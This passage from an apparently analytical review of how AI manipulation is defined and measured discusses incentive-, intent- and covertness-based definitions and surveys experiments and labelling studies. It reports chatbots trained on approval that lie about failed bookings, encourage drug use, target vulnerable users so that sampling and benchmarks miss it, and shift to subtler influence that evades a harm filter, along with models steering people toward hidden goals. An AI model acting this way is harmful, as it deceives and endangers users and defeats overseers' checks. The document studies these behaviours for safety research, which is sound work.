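Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure that includes such cases, which they call the degree of blameworthiness. It starts with how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and reduces this if the alternative was costlier for the agent:

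(P_action − P_alternative) × (N − extra cost) / N

The P terms are the chances of the outcome, and N determines how far cost excuses the agent. The full measure takes the highest result over all the alternatives and never goes below zero. If the crash stories raise the chance of a cancelled trip from 5% to 30% and a gentler selection would cost the app 2 units, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 when N is 10 and 0.245 when N is 100.

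The measure can also use the probabilities an agent should have assigned, which matters for a doctor who never read a drug's warnings. It could likewise cover a careless app. But someone would then have to decide what the app's developers should have known, how far the cost of acting differently excuses them, and whether a cancelled trip is a bad thing. A definition built on this measure would be close to a harm-based one.

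### What evaluators can find out about a language model

To apply an incentive-based definition, an evaluator needs to know the system's reward and have a causal model of how the system's behaviour affects it. The developer of a language model knows the reward. Developers commonly train these models on human feedback, where people compare finished answers and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that this may encourage a model to win over its judges by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

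The chain of arrows in this case runs through the judges. A member of the public who talks to the finished model may not be in the diagram at all, because her reaction does not affect the model's reward. If the model flatters her, it does so because flattering the judges was rewarded. An incentive-based definition can explain how the model came to flatter people, but an evaluator who applied it only to her conversation would find no incentive.

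The intent test requires more information, because the evaluator needs to know what the model predicts and values. Kenton and colleagues warn that we cannot just ask a system what it is trying to do, since we would not know whether to believe the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that determining whether an agent intended an outcome is computationally very hard in general, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

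Researchers may be able to get around this, because when they draw a causal influence diagram, they can treat a system as pursuing an objective if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. An evaluator who takes it can test for intent by changing the conversation. Suppose a companion model guilt-trips 30% of simulated users who say they might leave. The evaluator then tells the model that the user has already decided to stay, and the figure falls to 4%. The model seems to use guilt mainly when it could change the user's decision, which is roughly what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second condition requires.

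However, a model that only copies human conversation would probably pass the same test. Characters in novels do not plead with people who have already agreed to stay, so a good imitation of them would not either. The model might also treat the added line as false, or react to its wording. More varied tests could reduce these last two problems. Imitation is harder to rule out, because copying people who act with intent produces much the same behaviour as having intent.

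### Combining incentive, intent and covertness

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., revised October 2023) proposes in its abstract that a system is manipulative if it behaves as though it had an incentive to change a human or another agent and were pursuing that incentive intentionally and covertly.

The words "as though" let an evaluator count the copied guilt trip as manipulation, provided it was covert, without deciding whether the model had an incentive or anything like a plan. She needs to see many conversations with the model, but she doesn't need to know its reward or inner workings. The definition doesn't require harm, and calling something manipulative under it doesn't settle whether it was wrong.

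The covertness condition narrows the definition the most. If each system in the six cases from the first section earns reward for the response it gets, tests of incentive and intent alone would flag all six, including the tutor. They would also flag the agent that gives its overseer honest reasons for more access, a case that Kenton and colleagues' definition misses. Adding covertness excludes the smoking warnings, and it excludes the tutor if the pupil knows what the exercises are for. The crash stories remain if the system hides why it chose them, and so does a plot twist.

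But the covertness condition again excludes the agent if it openly says that it wants access and why. It also excludes much of what Irving does to Tonya, because she can see what he is trying to do. A security team would do better to drop the condition when the person influenced is an overseer and accept the extra alarms, since there are few overseers and their conversations with the systems they control are probably a small share of the total.

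The phrase "as though" also makes the definition somewhat vague. One evaluator may see a chatbot's compliments as a strategy to keep a user talking, while another sees only politeness. They can settle this by checking which description better predicts what the chatbot does when the user says goodbye, but sometimes both will predict it equally well. Carroll and colleagues think that many gaps remain in defining and measuring manipulation. They conclude that precautions are justified because nobody can yet rule out that systems accidentally learn to manipulate people.

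### When preferences change

One might avoid the problem by giving the system an objective that never rewards unwanted influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine this idea. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant is rewarded for her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health earns more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice would then end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

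Standard methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a model in which each action can change both the world and the preferences by which the person judges it. A designer then has to decide which preferences count, and the researchers compare eight ways to do so.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | It can pay to make her easier to please |
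| Final reward | Those she ends up with | What she wanted earlier counts for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | It can lock them in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, which the system must leave to develop naturally | Often only inaction qualifies |
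| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | It can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system rewarded for satisfying a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can still make the person unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial preferences talks him into becoming a poet and then keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

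Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a system to influence someone only if every set of preferences she has or could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. It then excludes any plan that another permitted plan beats on at least one set of preferences without doing worse on the rest. ParetoUD protects Bob from the conspiracy theories because his present self objects, and it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana because her tired self objects.

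The paper's abstract concludes that all eight objectives either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too cautious. The examples support this, but they are small invented cases that show each objective can go wrong, not how often it would. The privileged reward also fits this conclusion poorly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say there is nothing wrong with it if the designers choose preferences that lead to good behaviour. They object that choosing them requires a value judgement, and that serving the chosen preferences can still change the person's actual ones, as it does with Derek. They also show only that a simple solution may not exist, not that every other objective would fail.

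People have preferences about how their preferences change. Diana might want to become someone who enjoys exercise, and Bob might dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' formalism can express such preferences only indirectly. They suggest that letting people judge these changes explicitly could help to capture which influence is legitimate, a promising idea that their formalism leaves mostly unexplored. An evaluator could then rely on Diana's judgement instead of the evaluator's own, although a system might influence her judgement too.

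A definition of manipulation only has to sort behaviour, whereas an objective must also specify what the system should do instead. The failure of the eight objectives therefore does not rule out a neutral definition. But a definition that uses only the diagram and the rewards must treat Bob's and Diana's cases alike, so it either wrongly flags the personal trainer or misses the conspiracy recommender. Flagging both is tolerable for monitoring, since a reviewer who reads the two conversations will usually see the difference in a minute or two. If a developer used the same definition as a penalty in training, no reviewer would catch the error, and the system would learn not to motivate Diana to exercise.

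## Experiments with models and human participants

The recommenders and personal trainers in these calculations are hypothetical. Researchers have also trained a language model on users' approval to see what it would learn, and others have measured how much models can change people's beliefs.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what users liked, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

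- In the therapy setting, a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs.
- In the booking setting, a user asks for something like a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- In the advice setting, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- In the politics setting, a user asks a question that gives away her opinion.

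Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices. It had tended to agree with users about politics from the start, and came to endorse even their most extreme views.

This is what we would expect if a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to influence the people who give it. But an incentive-based definition fits some of the settings better than others. A user who believes that her flight is booked gives a thumbs-up, so the reward depends on her belief. In the advice setting it depends on what she does, because a simulated user who tries the harmful thing enjoys it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the therapy setting the user already wants the drug and likes being told to take it, so the chatbot can earn its reward without changing what she wants. An evaluator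 who looked for an incentive to change her desires would find none, although this is perhaps the most alarming of the four behaviours.

Williams and colleagues tested whether feedback from a sensible majority would keep the chatbot from behaving badly. They divided the users in the therapy setting into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement of their bad habits, and a larger group, who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them.

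This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. On public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training, so these tests did not reveal the behaviour either.

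The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such a question is harder to recognise as harmful than a lie about a booking. Filtering in effect taught the chatbot to influence people in ways that the filter did not detect. Any definition that developers build into training could similarly teach a model to use forms of influence that fall just outside that definition.

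It is harder to say whether the chatbot intended to influence anyone. When the researchers let it reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful replies by saying they were good for the user, and it quite often planned to deceive users for their benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because training had rewarded only the replies. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for a wish to do harm would rarely have found one, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies. The chatbot also treated two users differently when only their described character differed, which is better evidence. As in the intent test, this comparison shows what happens to the behaviour when the evaluator changes what the system stands to gain.

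No real users took part in this experiment, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in larger models from another family, Gemma-2. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

### Steering ten thousand people

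In the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, the users were real and the model's goal came from its instructions. The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. Each of them then had one of three experiences:

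- Under explicit steering, they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Under non-explicit steering, they talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- In the control group, they turned over information cards that favoured one side.

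Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition, ask to speak to a financial adviser, or give up some of a cash bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The researchers say that a belief flipped if the participant began on the opposite side from the model or cards and ended on theirs. A belief strengthened if she began neutral or on their side and moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80 on a scale that ends at 100. The study's counts give these percentages:

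| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The model clearly outperformed the cards on policy and finance. In health, its advantage was much smaller, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

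In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make someone doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four policy outcomes, two for belief and two for behaviour, differed significantly between these groups. Across all three domains, the groups differed significantly in three of twelve comparisons, all in finance or health, where the researchers did not count cues.

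The gap between the groups may be smaller than it looks. If cues occurred independently across responses, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one cue 84% of the time under explicit steering and 37% of the time without it. That difference is still large, yet it had little effect. The most likely explanation is that the model's arguments accounted for most of its influence on participants, since both versions argued for one side for at least five exchanges.

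Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them. These correlations don't show what the cues caused. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, so guilt would correlate with failure even if it had no effect. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

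### How reliably a judge can find the cues

Another language model, acting as a judge, counted the cues. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, made up largely of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. That set contained no obvious negatives, so the lower figure probably understates the judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations.

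A further check with simulated participants supports the overall pattern. When the researchers told the model only to help participants decide, the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of responses, compared with 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The judge therefore does not flag responses indiscriminately, and giving the model a side to argue for seems to be enough to produce many such cues.

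Agreement on the difficult cases was poor. On a small sample, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues count this comparison in the judge's favour, but 0.15 is very low. The definitions of the cues may be partly responsible. An appeal to fear has to provoke "excessive" negative emotion, and one form of maligning is to blame somebody "unfairly". People who disagree about how dangerous facial recognition is will disagree about whether a warning exaggerates the danger, even if they read the transcript carefully. The cue counts are a tractable measure of process harm, but they depend partly on the raters' own views.

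### Belief change in place of harm

Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, because it would be unethical to do participants real harm. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented. The model promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and the researchers counted success with either fund the same way. But persuading a cautious saver to choose a safe fund that suits her does her no harm.

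The experiment therefore measures whether people changed, but not whether the change was against their interests, as it must be to count as outcome harm. It also does not separate the effects of manipulation from those of honest argument. Both may contribute to the result, so the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

The control group's results show a problem with reading the measure as harm. In health, the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of participants, about as many as explicit steering did. Each card gave a supposed user's review of a supplement, and it would be strange to conclude that reading a few of these was as harmful as talking to a model instructed to manipulate. Comparing the model with the cards avoids this conclusion, but it makes the result depend on a baseline again. Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer participants' beliefs about supplements than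 the cards did, but it might look effective compared with no information at all.

Measures of belief and behaviour can also give opposite results. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make a commitment or give up money. An evaluator who wanted a single proxy for harm would have to decide whether belief or behaviour matters more.

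Harm-based definitions are therefore hard to apply before a model's release, at least if they require serious harm. Experimenters could come closer to measuring harm by using questions that have an agreed answer. For example, they could give participants a small budget and a choice between two loans, one of which costs more and has no advantages, then record how often a model persuades them to take the more expensive one. The losses would be real but too small to do harm. This method would work only where nobody disputes what counts as a loss, which excludes most of the policy questions in this study.

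### Hidden aims

*The Hidden Puppet Master* does classify the direction of influence as harmful or beneficial. In its experiment, 1,035 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom each picked an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. In two of the six conditions the model had a harmful hidden aim, in two it had a beneficial one, and in two it had none. In one condition of each pair, the model tailored its replies to the participant's profile.

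The ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief, which is more informative than the average change.

The researchers had to decide beforehand which beliefs were harmful. For people who asked whether to start investing, they chose the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments, and few would object to that choice. For people who felt lonely, they chose the belief that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, though some of these people may be right to believe it.

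Existing tools for detecting manipulation gave almost no information about how far a person's belief had moved. The researchers applied the prompts from four earlier projects to all the conversations, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at 0.137. GPT-4o did better when they asked it to predict each participant's new rating directly. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones, though its typical error was about 20 points out of 100.

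This agrees with the DeepMind result that more cues did not bring more success. *The Hidden Puppet Master* similarly reports that in an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), a hidden aim alone influenced people's decisions nearly as much as a hidden aim combined with explicit psychological strategies. Measures of process and measures of effect therefore identify largely different conversations, so evidence from one kind of measure cannot support a definition based on the other.

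Raters may find aims easier to recognise than tactics. Two trained annotators agreed well on how far the model was pursuing a hidden aim (alpha of 0.80), but much less on which tactic it was using (0.47). This is mildly encouraging for intent-based definitions. However, the first figure comes from only 17 conversations, and if the annotators knew which aims the researchers had assigned, their task was easier than it would be with a real product.

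*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment that made covert manipulation visible to some participants. All 488 participants talked to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was steering them towards a harmful hidden aim. After the model's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on its manipulative replies, and could open a reply to see the tactic and the aim it might serve. These participants moved 78% less towards the model's aim than the 250 who saw no disclosures.

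Alan Strudler's account suggests testing for manipulation by explaining how an influence works and seeing whether it still works. The experiment comes close to that test, and by that test most of the influence was manipulative. But the warning might also have made people distrust good advice, and no group received the same warning about an honest model. The researchers also chose the statements on which people's beliefs had shifted most in the earlier experiment, so the effect may be smaller for other beliefs.

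The labels came from the model, which had to plan its tactic before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model hardly agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106). Experimenters can therefore test a definition that requires covertness when they have written the hidden aim themselves, but with somebody else's chatbot they would first have to discover the aim.

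The study also suggests a way to approximate Tarsney's standard of what a person would endorse on informed reflection. After revealing the hidden aim, the researchers asked participants to rate the advice again and say whether they still planned to act on it. If a participant no longer wants to follow the advice, that is some evidence that she would not have endorsed it. But she has had only a few minutes to reflect, and learning that somebody tried to manipulate her may put her off sound advice.

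### When facts do the persuading

A model can persuade many people without any of these tactics. Akbulut and colleagues summarise large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), which found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual content its responses contained, and less on personalisation or the model's size. Lin and colleagues (2025), in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, likewise found that AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

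If an evaluator measured manipulation only by its effect, a model that taught voters twenty true and relevant things would count as more manipulative than one that tried to frighten them and failed. That might be acceptable for monitoring how much AI systems influence elections, but as a measure of manipulation it would penalize the kind of argument that every philosophical account here is meant to protect.

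But a response packed with factual claims can still be dishonest. Some of the claims may be false, and true ones can mislead through selection, like the reports of real plane crashes. A reader is also unlikely to check every claim in a reply that makes twenty. To tell honest persuasion from manipulation, an evaluator has to check whether the claims are true and whether the selection is fair. Checking the claims takes a lot of work, and judging the selection requires a view about what the reader needed to know.

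### One name for different behaviours

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) asked whether a model that manipulates in one situation will also do so in others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios, varying whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, what was at stake, and how much success depended on manipulating. They defined manipulation by a model's outputs and made no claim about its intentions. What they counted as manipulation differed between their six settings.

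| Setting | What counts as manipulation |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values a resource by more than 10% |
| Debate | Moving a panel of AI jurors towards a false claim |
| Village | Contributing less than the full amount to a common pool |
| Sales | Giving a scripted buyer false or misleading answers |
| Committee | Privately rating a favoured candidate too highly |
| Inbox | Keeping certain emails from a user |

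How models ranked on manipulation in one setting barely predicted how they ranked in the others. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales conversations. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only six models, but nothing in these results suggests a stable tendency to manipulate.

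The six measures may rank models differently partly because the definition is broad enough to cover lying, free-riding, bias and persuasion. A villager who keeps its tokens is selfish, but it need not have influenced anybody's beliefs. The committee measure comes from a private rating that the model gives before any discussion, when nobody has heard from it. Neither would count as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because no person has registered anything from the agent and responded.

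Zaman and colleagues also found that the main drivers of the behaviour differed between settings. In debate, sales and committee, where models could gain by distorting facts, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most. In the other three settings, where models could gain by misstating their commitments or by acting manipulatively, instructions and stakes mattered more. The researchers correctly predicted in advance that the inbox setting would follow this pattern. The evidence is limited because it comes from only six settings. Once the analysis allows for this, a difference of the observed size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

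Zaman and colleagues' results on stakes bear only indirectly on incentive-based definitions. In bargaining, a heavy penalty for lying almost eliminated lying in five of the six models but hardly changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B. Merely telling a model that something counted towards its performance had little effect on average, and Zaman and colleagues conclude that such statements are inert. That seems too strong, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to them substantially in the inbox setting.

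These incentives are payoffs in a game or sentences in a prompt, whereas incentive-based definitions concern the reward used to train the system. That kind of reward can strongly shape behaviour, as it did with the chatbot that learned to target vulnerable users. A model that ignores a line about performance in its prompt may therefore still have an incentive to manipulate from its training.

### What each definition would count

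The table treats simulated users as real people. "Unknown" means that the system's goal came from its instructions and it is unclear from the experiment whether its training rewarded the influence. The security-motivated column uses Kenton and colleagues' definition, and the harm-based column uses a definition that requires outcome harm.

| Observed behaviour | Security-motivated | Harm-based | Incentive-based | Intent-based |
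|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot trained on approval encourages a vulnerable user to take drugs | Yes, if she comes to underrate the risk | Yes, if she takes them | Only if pleasing her counts as influence | Probably, since it advises other users well |
| It says that a failed booking succeeded | Yes | Yes, if she loses her trip | Yes | Probably |
| It talks a user out of a trip it could not book | Yes, if the doubts are unfounded | Only if the trip was worthwhile | Yes | Probably |
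| A model with a hidden goal appeals to guilt, and the participant does not move | No | No | Unknown | Yes, if guilt was meant to move her |
| A model with a beneficial hidden aim changes a belief by flattery | Yes, if flattery bypassed deliberation | No | Unknown | Yes |
| A model changes a voter's mind with accurate and fairly chosen facts | No | Only if the change is bad for the voter | Yes, if training rewarded persuasion | Yes, if it was trying to persuade |
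| One-sided information cards change a preference | No, because no agent benefits | Only if the new choice is worse | No | No |
| An agent follows instructions to keep emails from its user | Probably, if the user then acts as though none had arrived | Yes, if missing them costs the user something | Unknown | Yes, if it acted to keep the user uninformed |

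## Labelling studies and observations of systems in use

Several of these verdicts are uncertain or conditional, and two careful evaluators might reach different ones. A definition isn't tractable if evaluators who apply it get different results, so researchers need to know how often people who read the same conversation agree on whether it is manipulative.

### Agreement beyond chance

Simply counting how often two people agree can mislead, because people who flag few conversations will agree about most of them by luck. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations and each flags 10 as manipulative. Five of their flags coincide, so they agree about 90 conversations: five that both flagged and 85 that neither did. But if each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have agreed about 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

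κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these reviewers, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had flagged 50 conversations, 45 of them the same, they would still have agreed on 90, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and κ would have been 0.8. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha is similar.

A low chance-corrected agreement score can mean that the behaviour is rare, not that the labellers are confused. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this warning about its own yes-or-no labels. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with those of language models acting as judges. One judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the humans about sycophancy 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27 because few responses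 were sycophantic.

### How far labellers agree

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Three students from a pool of 17 read each dialogue and said whether it contained elements of mental manipulation.

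This definition, like Kenton and colleagues', requires that the manipulator benefit, but it requires none of their three causes. Read literally, it covers a job applicant who makes a good impression. One technique on the accompanying list includes logical reasoning that makes others lower their defences. The students presumably relied partly on their own sense of "manipulation", and Wang and colleagues report that some set a higher threshold than others.

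All three students agreed on 2,915 of the dialogues, so any two of them agreed about 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.596, which is usually considered moderate agreement. How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how an evaluator combines the answers.

| Rule for calling a dialogue manipulative | Dialogues out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| At least one student says yes | 3,101 |
| At least two say yes | 2,818 |
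| All three say yes | 2,016 |

A security team could use the first rule, since it would rather read a dialogue that divides people than miss it. Someone who wants to punish manipulation should prefer the last. A vague definition can therefore still be usable for monitoring, at the price of about 1,100 disputed dialogues. (The researchers had picked out dialogues likely to contain manipulation, so these counts say nothing about how common it is.)

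Other studies have put similar questions to labellers:

- Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, took 220 dialogues from *Survivor*, a television contest in which players scheme against each other. They describe mental manipulation as a deceptive tactic for controlling or influencing thoughts and emotions for personal gain. Five students labelled each dialogue.
- *CLAIM* (2025) concerns courtroom dialogues. Its four labellers were the researchers themselves, who drew on earlier research and on inferences from language models.
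- *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) evaluates persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. Annotators checked the findings of the study's scorer, and two of them rated the same 53 transcripts.
- Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACTeen*, asked about social influence in general, in 1,021 short texts about teenagers. A language model wrote the texts and people edited them.

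| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CLAIM* | Whether a courtroom dialogue is manipulative | 0.68 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative a chatbot was, from 1 to 5 | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a film dialogue contains manipulation | 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Whether a *Survivor* dialogue contains manipulation | 0.429 |
| Szczęsny and colleagues | How clearly social influence is present | 0.414 |
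| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Yes-or-no questions about agents' behaviour | 0.27 |

The studies use different measures and materials, so small differences between their figures mean little. The highest figure comes from people who wrote the labelling scheme and had the same kind of help, which people new to the scheme would not have. The second comes from only 17 conversations, and the two annotators gave the same rating to six of them.

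In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the annotators agreed with the scorer more often (75%) than with each other (68%). The scorer may be better than people at recognising influence, or it may tend towards the most common view while each annotator departs from it in a different way. The annotators rejected about a third of the findings labelled manipulation, social engineering or commitment, compared with about a fifth for the other techniques.

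Researchers often remove disputed cases before they publish a dataset. *CLAIM* kept only the dialogues on which most labellers agreed. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), which labels 5,000 dialogues from web videos using the same definition as Wang and colleagues, filtered out low-quality labels. This filtering makes sense for training a detector, but it leaves fewer borderline cases to train on, and a system trying to evade the detector would produce those cases.

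### Which features people can recognise

Szczęsny and colleagues asked separate questions about intention, consequences and the target's reaction, so their results are relevant to which definitions people could apply. Five people annotated each text: a teenager aged 18 or 19, a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the target gave in (0.914) and fairly well on how strongly the target resisted (0.680). They agreed much less on how openly the influencer's intention was expressed (0.303), and hardly at all on how serious the consequences of giving in would be (0.143).

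In one text, a mother objects to her son's ripped jeans and compares him with a neater classmate. A teenage annotator and a communication expert both thought her intention was open, but they described it differently. The teenager wrote that she wanted to make him conform and stop expressing himself, and rated the consequences as significant. The expert wrote that she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, and rated the consequences as moderate.

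This is a problem for harm-based definitions, because people can often see whether influence worked but can't tell from a short text how it will affect somebody's life. Even the near-perfect figure excludes 2,032 answers in which annotators said they could not tell whether the target gave in. Knowing more about the target would probably help, but some of the disagreement seems to be about what matters in a teenager's life, and more facts would not resolve that.

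The question about intention is closer to one about covertness, since someone can have a definite aim and hide it. The labelling by Khanna and colleagues' students is more informative about intent itself. The students found anger and shaming straightforward to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Recognising feigned innocence requires knowing that the speaker isn't innocent, which a transcript may not reveal.

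*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's predefined goals. Thirteen language models each held 1,000 conversations with a simulated user and wrote private reasoning before every reply. The human annotators and the AI judge read both the replies and the reasoning, which can reveal a plan that the reply conceals. However, the experimenters also gave each model an objective in an instruction hidden from the user, so they had supplied part of the strategy and covertness that the labellers were looking for.

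### One set of responses, several rates

Kran and colleagues test for six "dark patterns" rather than using a general definition of manipulation. The term comes from the study of websites and apps, where it means designs that push users into doing things they did not mean to do. A labeller checks, for example, whether a chatbot favours its own maker's products, or changes the meaning of a statement while correcting its grammar. The researchers gave 14 models 660 prompts written to provoke these patterns.

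The three AI judges agreed most with human labels on "harmful generation", with kappas from 0.90 to 0.98. But this category covers any potentially harmful response, including an essay praising starvation diets written for a user who requested one. Such an essay may be dangerous, but writing it hardly manipulates the user. Agreement was much lower on favouring the chatbot maker's products (0.44 to 0.49) and on changing a statement's meaning (0.42 to 0.56), which are better candidates for manipulation.

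Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o agreed with humans to a similar degree, with overall kappas of 0.75 and 0.71, but when they judged the same responses, Claude found dark patterns in 32% and GPT-4o in 48%. For changed meanings, the figures were 49% and 79%. A developer who reported only one judge's rate could therefore make a model look much better or worse, even if people had checked that judge.

The category "user retention" is another concrete label that can include too much. It covers attempts by the chatbot to foster a sense of friendship, potentially leading to more use. Many of the prompts come from lonely users who ask for a friendly chat. If a chatbot provides one, the label can apply even though the user got what she wanted and nobody has shown that she will use the chatbot more.

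### What ordinary judgement can settle

Labelling studies show how far people agree on what counts as manipulation, but they can't show why, because real conversations differ in too many ways at once. A vignette experiment can isolate the reasons. The experimenter writes several versions of one story and asks different people whether each describes manipulation. For example, Irving might cause Tonya to cancel her plan. Varying whether he intends this, whether cancelling hurts her, and whether she knows what he is doing produces eight versions.

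As an invented example, suppose that hiding Irving's aim raised the share of people who said "manipulation" from 40% to 70%, while adding harm raised it only to 45%. Ordinary usage of the word would then depend much more on covertness than on harm. Harm might also matter only when the influence is hidden, and a researcher would have to test the two features together to discover this.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, see some value in research of this kind, because philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western countries. But they also raise the objection that if manipulation is a technical concept that takes expertise to grasp, like "force" in physics, we may learn little about its nature by surveying laypeople.

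The objection is strong when the definition is a tool for oversight. An overseer who wants to hear about every attempt to gain more access has no reason to exclude honest requests just because the public wouldn't call them manipulative. The objection is weaker when laypeople have to apply the definition, as the students did with the film dialogues. If the written definition conflicts with what they ordinarily mean by "manipulation", their labels will partly reflect that ordinary meaning.

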